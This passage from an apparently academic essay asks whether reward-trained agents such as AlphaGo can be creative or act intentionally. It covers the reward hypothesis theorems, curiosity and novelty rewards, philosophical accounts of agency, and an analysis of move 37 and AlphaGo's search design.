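Roitblat's other complaint was that rewards select among alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way of representing the board, a tree of possible moves and a method for searching it, so its options never included stacking the stones or throwing the board on the floor. He is right that reward alone creates nothing and that the designers' contribution was large. But in the supermarket example the designer supplied only left, right and straight on, and the agent assembled them into a route. Training also changes which alternatives the agent produces next, because each success makes some turns more likely and so gives later searches a better starting point.

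"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, restated their position. They argued that future agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience instead of from human data. If people score an action before seeing its results, the agent cannot discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore preferred rewards based on measurable consequences, such as heart rate and sleep for a user who wants to get fitter, or exam results for one learning a language. They also proposed that the system should learn which measurements to reward from how satisfied the user is. The reward would then no longer be fixed in code, but the user's satisfaction would still be the measure of success.

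### What a reward can express

All this assumes that a designer can express the goal as a reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that this is always possible, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. This hypothesis about goals differs from the claim in "Reward is enough", which is about the abilities an agent develops by pursuing a goal.

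Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who responds only to reward. They let Alice describe a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of the sequences of events that behaviours produce. They then asked whether a "Markov" reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, could always convey the task to Bob. They proved that for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward can convey. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

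A smaller case of the same kind shows why. An agent passes through two rooms and switches on a red or a blue lamp in each. The task is to use different colours, in either order. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ the rewards in the second. The two acceptable behaviours have these returns:

R₁ + γB₂ and B₁ + γR₂

The two unacceptable ones, red twice and blue twice, have these:

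R₁ + γR₂ and B₁ + γB₂

Each pair adds up to the same total, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable behaviours worth more than both unacceptable ones. The obstacle is that the task depends on the past, while the reward depends only on the present. The designer can remove it by including the colour of the first lamp in the agent's description of its situation, then giving a reward of 1 for a different colour in the second room.

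Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by generating random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checking whether any reward could single out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. The researchers also found an efficient method that produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will be in may not be able to write the right one.

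Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals fit. They treated a goal as a preference between possible histories, a history being everything the agent observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preference obeys five rules:

1. Completeness: of any two histories, one is better or they are equally good.
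2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
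5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a number between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the difference but never reverse it.

When a preference follows these rules, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues as h is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The lamps break the fifth rule because blue is the better second choice if the first choice was red, but the worse one if the first was blue.

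Independence and continuity can fail when a driverless taxi is told to arrive as early as possible while keeping its average energy use below a fixed limit, since no saving of time makes up for exceeding the limit. Completeness fails when someone cannot rank two things and is not indifferent between them either, as may be the case with justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that representing a goal as a reward rules out incomparable values of this kind. A painter who cannot say whether a picture's tenderness makes up for its clumsiness may have such values. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows when rewards can express three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

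These theorems give only limited support to either side. A goal that no Markov reward can express need not be creative, as the lamp example shows. A reward can also represent a goal perfectly without giving the agent that goal. Bowling and colleagues prove their result for both the agent's own preferences and its designer's, but when the preferences are the designer's, the theorem doesn't establish what the agent comes to pursue.

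One counterexample from Abel and colleagues illustrates this gap. Two behaviours differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and no reward can make one better than the other. Bowling and colleagues reply that both lead to the same history, so a sensible goal has no reason to distinguish them. That is reasonable for a designer who cares only about results, but what the agent would have done elsewhere matters a great deal to anyone asking what it is trying to do, as it did with the two cleaning robots.

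The theorem also starts from a preference that someone already has. But McGregor, Mora McGinity and Griffiths suggest in *How Many Robots Does It Take?* that an artist's goal often drifts and may not exist until the work is under way. Someone could reward an artist for changing direction at the right moment, but whoever wrote the reward would need to know which changes were good.

### Rewards for curiosity, novelty and difference

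Some researchers have tried to loosen the designer's hold by rewarding something other than the result. Schmidhuber (2006), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, describes an agent that tries to predict what it will observe and earns reward whenever its predictor improves. If E is the predictor's error over everything observed so far, the reward is

r = E(before learning) − E(after learning)

Suppose an agent's reward is the amount by which learning reduces its prediction error. A blank wall gives no reward, because there is no error to reduce. Random flicker on a screen gives none either, because the error stays high however long the agent watches. A pattern that the agent can learn but hasn't yet learned might cut the error from 10 to 7, for a reward of 3. Once the agent knows the pattern, the reward stops and the agent does better to look elsewhere. The reward is intrinsic because it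 depends on the agent's own learning, and the designer doesn't need to know what the agent will find interesting.

Schmidhuber explains art and creativity as by-products of this reward. For him, good art connects patterns that the observer had not connected before, and it surprises the observer until it becomes familiar and boring. The theory captures newness and surprise, two of Boden's three conditions, rather well. It is weaker on the third, value, because a thick book of bus timetables might teach the predictor as much as a symphony.

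Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and dropped the goal from the search. In "Abandoning Objectives" (2011), they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The usual method breeds from the robots that finish nearest to the exit. In their harder maze, this favored robots that ended up in dead ends near the exit, because the true path began by leading away from it. Their "novelty search" instead bred from robots that finished far from where earlier robots had finished. It solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the usual method solved it in 3.

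This experiment used evolution, not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but the result bears on both. A search guided by a measure of progress can miss a solution that a search ignoring progress can find. The method still depended on the researchers' decision to count robots as different when they finished in different places. If they had counted every small change in route as novel, the robots could have kept earning credit indefinitely without leaving the first corridor.

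Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, turned AlphaZero into a team of chess players that share one network, and rewarded the players for differing from one another as well as for winning. They tested the team on puzzles that included positions devised by the mathematician Roger Penrose. In one of his best-known positions, Black has much stronger pieces, but they are stuck in awkward places. An experienced human sees that White can hold a draw, while powerful programs judge that Black is winning. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*, AlphaZero alone solved fewer than 4% of 53 Penrose puzzles, while the team of up to ten players solved more than half. The team was also 50 Elo rating points stronger at ordinary chess, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against the original AlphaZero.

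Quanta Magazine also reports that AlphaZero solved 96% of the Penrose puzzles when the researchers trained it on games that began from the puzzle positions. It was still rewarded for winning, so its earlier failure came largely from the positions it had practised, not from its reward. The team may have succeeded simply because ten players with different habits are more likely than one to include a player who suits a given puzzle. Choosing the right player is a different skill from having a new idea, but human groups that brainstorm work in much the same way, and few people think this makes their ideas less creative.

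### Whose standard it is

A sceptic can accept all these results and still point out that a person chose every reward. Schmidhuber chose to reward better prediction, Lehman and Stanley decided what counted as different, and Zahavy's group chose to add a bonus for variety. If a further reward selected among these, a designer would have to choose that one too.

The usual reply is that people did not choose their basic drives either. Silver and colleagues suggest that natural selection acted like a reward for reproductive success and gave animals internal rewards from which they learn during their lives. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) states that if the reward hypothesis holds for human learners, then evolution shaped the reward signals in our bodies over millions of years, though the basis on which they arise is far from obvious.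 If an unchosen drive ruled out creativity, human curiosity could not count as creative any more than Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity could.

Glukhov rejects this picture of evolution. He argues that most genetic variation makes little difference to fitness, and that evolution explores possibilities without aiming at reproductive success or anything else. He may be right, but the reply depends only on the fact that people begin life with drives they did not choose, whether or not evolution maximises anything.

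Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, finds a different weakness in the comparison. It is easy to imagine a person choosing actions to earn points on a screen, but much less clear that ordinary life has this structure. Someone who touches a hot stove is presumably punished, but the punishment could be the contact with the stove, the signal in the nerves or the pain. Alexander compares the idea that people are reinforcement learners to Newtonian physics, which is a useful approximation but not literally true. In a trained agent, by contrast, the reward is a definite number computed by a specific piece of code.

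This matters when people revise their ends. Someone may train for years to become a lawyer, decide that winning cases no longer seems worthwhile, and take up pottery. Monks give up having children, and hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. A defender of the parallel can say that one inherited drive has overruled another, for instance that the hunger striker's need for the respect of comrades outweighs the need to eat. In some cases this is probably right. But it is too easy to claim this about every case, because someone can always construct a reward afterwards to fit a fixed pattern of behaviour, as the reward of +1 for the intended action showed. To show that reward alone explains how people revise their ends, one would have to identify the reward independently and use it to predict which ends they will give up.

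Trained agents can also change what they pursue from moment to moment. A curious agent moves on when a pattern becomes boring, and the pebble collector might give up quarrying for trade. These are changes of means or of subordinate goals, and training still keeps or discards them according to the original reward. Even an agent that can rewrite its own program may still be guided by a standard that someone else set. Schmidhuber describes a hypothetical "Gödel machine" that may alter any part of its software, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved that the change would increase its utility, which the user defines.

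The former lawyer seems to have done something different, because a career in pottery may look like failure by the standard that guided the years of study. The change may serve a deeper standard that the lawyer had all along, or the lawyer may have adopted a new one. These theorems cannot settle that question about people. If people can adopt new standards, the parallel with evolved drives no longer works against the objection that an agent cannot revise its measure of success. It still works against the simpler objection that an agent cannot be creative because its drives came from somewhere else.

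## Philosophical arguments: whether creativity needs intention and whether trained agents have it

A person can act on purpose even if evolution supplied all their basic drives. Many philosophers think creativity requires this ability, and that a process without purposes could produce new and valuable things forever without being creative. Others think only the product matters, in which case experts can judge a trained agent's creativity by its moves alone. If creativity does require intention, we also need to know whether the agent acts intentionally, and philosophers disagree about what that takes.

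### Snowflakes and lucky moves

Suppose a snowflake forms in a shape that has never existed before and everyone who sees it finds it beautiful, and a Go program that picks its moves at random happens to pick a brilliant one that no master had considered. Both the snowflake and the move are new and valuable, so they meet the standard definition of a creative product. The move is also surprising enough to meet Boden's definition, which also requires surprise.

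A defender of the product view can accept that the snowflake and the lucky move are both creative, and that the snowflake is a creative product with no creative maker. Paul and Stokes disagree. In *Attributing Creativity*, they argue that creativity requires the process to meet some condition, and in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, they hold that real creativity is an expression of agency. On this view, the snowflake isn't creative because nobody did anything to make it, and the lucky move isn't creative because it was picked by lottery rather than for a reason.

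On Berys Gaut's more detailed account, a creative maker needs a purpose, some understanding of the task, judgement about how to carry it out, and the ability to evaluate the result. He calls this "flair", and Helliwell's *Can AI create with flair?* treats it as the distinctive part of his account. The lottery has no flair, but suppose the program draws fifty moves by lottery, plays out the consequences of each, and keeps the best. The moves are still drawn at random, but the program now evaluates them, much as a painter might spill paint and keep the stain because it improves the picture.

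So randomness alone doesn't disqualify the lucky move. Reinforcement learning resembles the second program, since exploration produces actions and reward selects among them. It is less clear whether this selection counts as the agent's own judgement, because a learning rule that someone else wrote does the selecting during training.

Requiring an agent also has a drawback. *Creativity Without Agency* (2023) points out that the traditional view closely ties the value of a creative product to its being some agent's work, which may affect how we value the natural world. Natural selection produced orchids and peacocks' tails without intention. Calling that process creative means dropping the requirement, though a defender of the requirement could answer that this confuses creativity with beauty. Another possibility is that only credit requires an agent. In that case, the fact that nobody deserves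 praise for an orchid would not show that natural selection isn't creative.

Some philosophers would require consistency instead of intention, so that a source is creative if it reliably produces new and valuable things. This rules out a lottery that picks a good move by chance, because its later moves will probably be bad, and it includes an agent that keeps finding strong moves nobody has seen. The problem is that it also seems to count a cloud as creative, since a cloud keeps producing beautiful new snowflakes.

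Fernandez (2025) rejects the agency requirement in the master's thesis *Emerging Ideas* and proposes that a creative result must in some sense be independent of a rule. A procedure may produce the result, as long as we cannot tell from the procedure when such a result will appear. Fernandez uses this to explain why creative computers feel like borderline cases. A result seems less creative once someone spells out the steps that led to it, even though the result hasn't changed. If that is right, some of our reluctance to call machines creative comes from how much we know about them, and we might feel the same about composers if we knew as much about their brains.

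The philosopher Sean Kelly sets a higher standard for creativity in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019). He denies that a monkey who typed *Othello* by accident would be a great playwright, or that a toddler who hits a new sequence of notes is creative. His example of a creative artist is Schoenberg, who changed what people understand music to be. Kelly admits that we could easily build a machine that rewrote its own rules of composition and produced music just as strange. But people could see in Schoenberg's music a vision of what the world should be, and Kelly argues that we cannot see a machine's output that way once we know an algorithm produced it.

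Kelly does not require the artist to be conscious of this vision. We only have to be able to interpret the work as expressing one, so his argument depends on the claim that we are never justified in interpreting an algorithm's work this way. He supports this claim by saying that algorithms are not moral agents and by rejecting the view that a human mind is a set of computations. Anyone who shares Dennett's view of the mind will reject both steps. Kelly also treats an arbitrary act and the output of an algorithm as equally unable to express a vision, although choosing a move by lottery is very different from searching through possible continuations.

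Kelly's remarks about Go are more persuasive. He grants that AlphaGo is creative in an important sense, but calls Go a "toy domain" because a strategy is good if and only if it wins. Nobody can change what counts as good in Go by playing it. This is the charge that the agent is reward-bounded in its standard. During a game, it applies to Lee Sedol as much as to AlphaGo, though Lee can also decide that something else matters more than Go. Kelly also says that a machine that proved an important theorem might count as a creative mathematician, but not one who reshapes mathematics as Emmy Noether did. His essay is therefore mainly about the deepest kind of creativity.

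### How people judge a robot painter

Philosophers' intuitions about such cases may be unusual. Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, put a similar case to 693 people in the United States, and kept the 511 who passed an attention check and didn't answer too quickly. Each participant read a short story in which a human or an autonomous robot either decided to make a picture or knocked paint onto a canvas while tidying the studio. In one experiment the result looked like an abstract painting, and in the other like a fairly realistic landscape. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the painting was art, whether an artist had made it, and whether the painter had wanted to make a painting, believed they were making one, and made it intentionally.

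Mikalonytė and Kneer measured the gap between ratings for the human and the robot with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When participants judged whether the painting was art, the gap in the human's favor was 0.33 for the abstract picture and 0.09 for the landscape, too small to distinguish from chance. When they judged whether an artist had made it, the gaps were 1.18 and 1.19.

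People also gave higher ratings to deliberate paintings and their makers, but many still accepted an accidental landscape as art. In both experiments, participants' belief that the painter had acted intentionally correlated more strongly with calling the painter an artist (0.42 and 0.49) than with calling the painting art (0.35 and 0.40). In *The Folk Concept of Art*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2023) ran two later experiments with 888 people and again found that intentional creation did not seem necessary for art.

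Ordinary usage therefore partly supports both sides, since people judge the painting largely as a product and the painter as an agent. But the participants only read descriptions, and they rated art and artists rather than creativity. A survey summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute did cover creativity, and found that people who attributed more agency also tended to attribute more creativity. Most respondents called artificial systems "tools". The correlation does not show which judgement leads to the other, and someone who already refuses to call a robot an artist might deny it intentions for that reason. These studies also cannot establish whether any real machine has intentions, as Mikalonytė and Kneer stress.

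### Dennett's intentional stance

Sceptics often argue that creativity requires agency, that agency is the capacity for intentional action, and that intentional action requires mental states, which machines lack. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* sets out this argument but holds that it is less straightforward than it looks. The argument depends largely on what intentional action requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that when people act intentionally, they typically act for reasons, and many philosophers also give intentions a special role in long-term planning. Philosophers and computer scientists have usually applied less demanding accounts to machines.

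Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a system will do. It involves treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett holds that if this strategy predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether the system "really" has beliefs and desires.

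*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions in three examples. Physics describes a falling stone better than a "want" to reach the ground does, because the want would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are equally simple descriptions. For AlphaGo's policy network, the part that suggests moves, the goal-based description is better, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and useful, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of an enormous list of numbers.

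By Dennett's standard, many trained agents act on purpose, but the standard is easy to meet. Assuming that AlphaGo wants to win helps a weak player predict that it will win, but not which move it will play. We can also take the intentional stance towards the policy network when it plays without any search, so the stance could succeed even if the network had only a vast number of fixed responses. Dennett would reply that having a desire is just having enough well-organised responses. Those who disagree would look for signs of planning inside the network.

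### Telling a goal from a rule

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches something move and compares two kinds of description. A "device" follows a rule that links its inputs to its actions. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

odds of agent to device = P(steps | agent) / P(steps | device)

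Suppose a triangle on a grid takes ten steps, all of them towards a red square to its right. If the square is its goal, let each of these steps have a probability of 0.9, to allow for mistakes. If the triangle moves at random in four directions, each step has a probability of 0.25. The odds in favour of the goal are

(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000 to 1

This looks decisive only because the alternative is random movement, which is a weak explanation. The same ten steps are exactly as probable from a device that steps right nine times out of ten as from an agent with the goal. The odds between these two explanations are therefore 1 to 1, and more steps to the right would not change them. To tell the two apart, the observer has to move the goal.

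Suppose the observer puts the square directly above the triangle, which then takes five steps up. If the square is the goal, each step still has a probability of 0.9. Under the rule, the three directions other than right share the remaining 0.1, so a step up has a probability of about 0.033. Each step therefore favours the goal by 27 to 1, and the five together by about 14 million to 1. Five more steps to the right would have favoured the rule just as strongly.

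In the full version of the test, the observer averages over all the rules a device could follow, all the goals an agent could have, and how often the triangle makes mistakes, so they don't need to guess a rule in advance. A device responds to the square in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 280 trillion rules, while an agent's goal is one of four coloured balloons. Suppose the triangle is already heading right and takes ten more steps across empty squares, towards one balloon and away from the best route to any other. These steps then have a probability of about 1/44 for an agent and 1/286 for a device, so the odds favour an agent by only 6.5 to 1. The odds can grow once the triangle has to turn corners to reach the balloon, because a device needs a separate response for each situation, while one goal may explain them all.

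Orseau and colleagues also let the goal change occasionally, because people change their minds. The result still depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any planner as a device with a planning program inside it, adding a fixed amount of complexity to the description, and the distinction between the two would be much weaker.

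Moving the two cleaning robots to the house with glass cabinets was a test of this kind. Passing such a test is better evidence of a goal than success in familiar surroundings, but it shows only that a goal describes the behaviour well.

### Goals that come from learning

Fred Dretske wanted to show that thoughts really cause behaviour, and he used learning to explain how. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when it sees a red pellet. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them tasty, and learning connects that state to pecking. If the state had indicated gravel, pecking would have brought no reward and no connection would have formed. The state therefore comes to cause pecking because of what it indicates. Dretske concludes that the state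 now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it "believes" one is there.

A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates the temperature and switches on the heating, but an engineer made that connection, so the thermostat did not learn it. Dennett questioned why learning should matter when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. Butlin answers that without the learning requirement, we would have to count thermostats and a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer as agents. He admits that this is not a full defence. It would not persuade Dennett, who accepted the thermostat as a very simple case.

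Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image-labelling program trained on correctly labelled pictures, meets them. Training gave it internal patterns that indicate pandas and cause it to answer "panda", and the patterns acquired that role because they indicate pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything, since its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

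Butlin therefore requires that the learning be sensitive to instrumental value, that is, to how an action changes the agent's situation and contributes to success over a whole episode. In the supermarket example, a left turn that brings no reward can still gain value from the corner it leads to. The trained agent turns left because doing so has helped it reach the shop. An agent that learns a map and looks ahead also qualifies. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not qualify, because its choices leave its situation unchanged. A planner that gets its whole model from a programmer does not qualify either, because it learns nothing.

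Butlin calls this minimal agency. It does not include reflecting on one's motives or making long-term plans. Whether a system has it depends partly on how the system was trained. In Butlin's example, programmers record what a reward-trained agent does in every state, then train a second network by supervised learning to give the same responses. The two behave identically, so the intentional stance fits both equally well. Butlin counts only the original as an agent, even after its training ends, because only its training was sensitive to the outcomes of actions.

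Some people will find that hard to accept. If the copy somehow learned to plan ahead as the original does, it would seem strange to say that only one of them is acting for a purpose. But Butlin has reasons for looking at history. A thing's history can determine what counts as success for it, just as natural selection makes pumping blood the function of a heart. On this approach, the robot that keeps filling glass cabinets may be failing at the goal its training gave it. If we took the intentional stance, we would more naturally say that it is succeeding at a different goal.

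Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when an agent controls its behaviour. His example is "projective simulation", a learning program whose memory is a network of remembered fragments. A signal starts a random walk through the fragments that ends in an action, and reward makes successful paths more likely. In a simple game, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and the program has to block the move without knowing at first what the arrows mean. If a designer had written in the correct response, the designer would be in control, but Räz argues that the program gains some control by learning the response for itself.

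He claims only a thin kind of agency, since nothing in the program represents a reason or an intention. His argument therefore works better against the objection that the behaviour belongs to the designer than against the objection that the program means nothing by it. The designer also still decides which responses earn reward.

Learning-based accounts also raise a difficulty about creativity, because a behaviour may stop being new to the agent before it has a purpose. When an exploring agent first stumbles on the short route to the shop, it makes a random turn, which is not an action in Butlin's sense. Later it makes the same turn because of where it leads, but by then the turn is no longer new to the agent. The delay between novelty and purpose is not always so long. A trained network may find a good move in a position it has never seen by drawing on similar ones, and an agent that searches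 ahead can discover a move and choose it for its consequences within one turn of play. In assessing AlphaGo, Halina gives this last ability the most weight.

### Goals that come from staying alive

In *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton think that neither useful predictions nor learning is enough. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool, a program that painted portraits of exhibition visitors, and requiring truthful answers. It painted a portrait in a certain way because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. It read the newspaper because its programmer told it to, and the programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. However long they question it, the program never gives a reason of its own. A Go agent would do little better, because it plays to win as a result of its designers rewarding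 winning.

Guckelsberger and colleagues are not satisfied by intrinsic reward either. In the Curious Whispers project, small robots listened for tunes that were somewhat different from those they had heard, but not too different, and made up their own when the other robots' tunes were not interesting enough. Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why such a robot should be curious at all instead of hiding in a dark room. If the only answer is that a designer chose curiosity, the goal is still the designer's.

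Guckelsberger and colleagues base their alternative on enactivism, a theory of mind that starts from living things. An organism continually rebuilds itself and may die if it stops. Food is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without it, regardless of what anyone else thinks. Following Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, they hold that a system has its own goals only if those goals arise from maintaining its own existence. They treat this as necessary for intentional agency but perhaps not sufficient. On this view, even very simple organisms can be creative in a minimal way, but a Go program does not act intentionally, because losing does not threaten its existence. Rewarding a robot for keeping its battery charged would not be enough, because a designer would again have supplied the value.

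The enactive account explains why a bacterium's needs seem to belong to it in a way that AlphaGo's reward does not. It explains human purposes less well. A composer may ruin her health to finish a symphony, and Guckelsberger and colleagues leave the question of how survival leads to art for later research. It also seems possible to act intentionally for a goal that someone else supplied. A professional who plays chess only because a sponsor pays her still intends to checkmate her opponent. The enactive argument may therefore be better at showing who owns a goal than whether a system has one.

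### What would have made the agent act differently

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention in 2018 that does not consider where an agent's goals come from. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed a related definition in "The Reasons that Agents Act" and applied it to reinforcement learning agents and language models. The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain to happen anyway.

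Suppose a cleaning robot values a clear floor at 10 and the effort of tidying at −1. Tidying also makes a noise that wakes the dog. Tidying is worth 9 to the robot, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the floor were going to be clear anyway, tidying would still be worth 9 but doing nothing would be worth 10, so the robot would do nothing. It therefore intends to clear the floor. If the dog were going to wake anyway, tidying would still be worth 9 and doing nothing 0, so the robot would still tidy. Waking the dog is therefore a side effect, even if the robot foresees it.

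Some actions have two purposes. If one trip across the room would both clear the floor and deliver a parcel, and either result alone would be worth the effort, the robot would still make the trip if one result were already certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat several outcomes as certain together and look for the smallest set that would change the robot's choice.

These calculations assume that we know what the robot values. If we use the designer's reward, we assume that the robot aims at it, which is the claim in dispute. A better test is to change the situation and watch. Suppose the robot can see that a person now clears the floor every evening. A robot that plans might stop tidying at once, which would be evidence about the aim it already has. A robot with a fixed habit would carry on. If training continues, the habit will probably fade too, because tidying takes effort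 and no longer gains anything, so stopping after more training may only be evidence of what the training selects for.

The definition also separates the intention to win from the intention to be original. If AlphaGo chooses moves for their expected effect on the result, it intends to win, because it would have no reason to prefer one move to another if it were certain to win whatever it played. It does not intend to be original, because it would still prefer the move most likely to win even if every available move were certain to strike people as original. The chess agents that Zahavy's group rewarded for variety are a less clear case. They may have learned to aim at being different, or they may just have acquired different habits. A philosopher who requires only that a creative maker act on purpose could accept the intention to win as enough, since a mathematician who finds a new kind of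 proof may have wanted only to prove the theorem.

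## AlphaGo's games as evidence of creativity

A player who is only trying to win can still play an original move. The usual example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. It is a good test case because DeepMind published the program's design and people have since analysed the game with stronger programs, so researchers can check how unusual the move was, how good it was, and roughly how AlphaGo came to play it.

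### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A stone on the third line from the nearest edge helps secure territory there, while a stone on the fourth line has more influence over the centre. Halina quotes a proverb that sums this up: "high move for influence, low move for territory".

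A shoulder hit is a stone that touches an opponent's stone diagonally, on the side facing the centre. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고의 ‘37수’, AGI 촉진 일으킨 불꽃*, a Korean newspaper article on the tenth anniversary of the match, describes it as a way to hold back an opponent's strength before it grows. But the opponent can usually extend along the edge and take the territory there. This territory is a narrow strip when the opponent's stone is on the third line. If the stone is on the fourth line, the shoulder hit has to go on the fifth, and the strip is one line wider. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver said that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

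As Black, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the right-hand edge. According to Silver, players were so shocked that they thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, was watching from DeepMind's London office. He told Dharna et al. that the colleague explaining the game was taken aback and said he would not expect to see the move in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

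Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, wrote in commentary quoted by Plaat that Lee had already gone out to smoke when AlphaGo played the move, though some accounts say he walked out in shock. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

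Dean also reports that DeepMind's engineers looked into the program and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on comparing programs with human players, gives a far lower figure of about 1 in 10 million. Both figures are predictions, and checking even the higher one would require showing the position to tens of thousands of strong players. The difference matters little here because the move was very unusual by either estimate.

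Rarity alone is not enough to show that a move is creative, because most terrible moves are rare too. *Leveling the Playing Field* also reports that AlphaGo gave a similarly low probability to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won. Anyone who counts a low probability as evidence of AlphaGo's creativity should also count it as evidence of Lee's.

### How much the move mattered

In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Silver also said the move ended up winning the game.

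KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, gives this story less support. Its estimate of who is winning hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves. It rates Lee's reply as sound and finds other moves for Black about equally good. Lee said after the game that he had never felt ahead.

The flat estimate is consistent with move 37 being brilliant, because a strong program's estimate already assumes that both sides will play well from then on, and only mistakes change it much. It does show that neither move 37 nor Lee's reply was a serious mistake, so that exchange probably did not decide the game. The existence of other good moves is the better reason to doubt that move 37 was decisive.

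The move may still have helped by unsettling Lee and using up his time. A baffling bad move could have done the same, so this effect is little evidence of the move's quality. The stone's usefulness a hundred moves later is also not strong evidence of foresight, because a stone near the centre has many chances to become useful in a long game, and AlphaGo could choose its later moves to take advantage of it.

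Move 37 can meet Boden's value condition even if it did not decide the game and was not the only good move. It was a good move that almost no strong player would have considered. But its reputation depends partly on the result, and people might remember it differently if Lee had won.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015. The version that played Lee was a later development of it. The published design has four trained parts:

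1. The first policy network learned from 30 million positions in games that people had played online. Given a new position, it predicted the expert's move correctly 57% of the time.
2. The second policy network began as a copy of the first and then learned by reinforcement, playing against earlier versions of itself. It won more than 80% of its games against the first network.
3. The value network learned to predict the winner from a position. Its training data were 30 million positions, each from a different game that the second policy network had played against itself.
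4. A fast policy, also trained on human games, matched the expert's move only 24% of the time but needed about two millionths of a second per move. AlphaGo used it to play out the rest of a game quickly.

During a match, AlphaGo ran simulations of how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move. P is the prior probability, which a policy network gives the move before any search. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that tried the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well, while the second favours moves with a high prior and moves that the search has seldom tried.

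When a simulation reached the edge of what the search had explored, AlphaGo evaluated the position with the value network and also played the game out with the fast policy. It averaged the two results and used the average to update Q for every move along the path. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest Q, because a few lucky simulations can give a bad move a high average.

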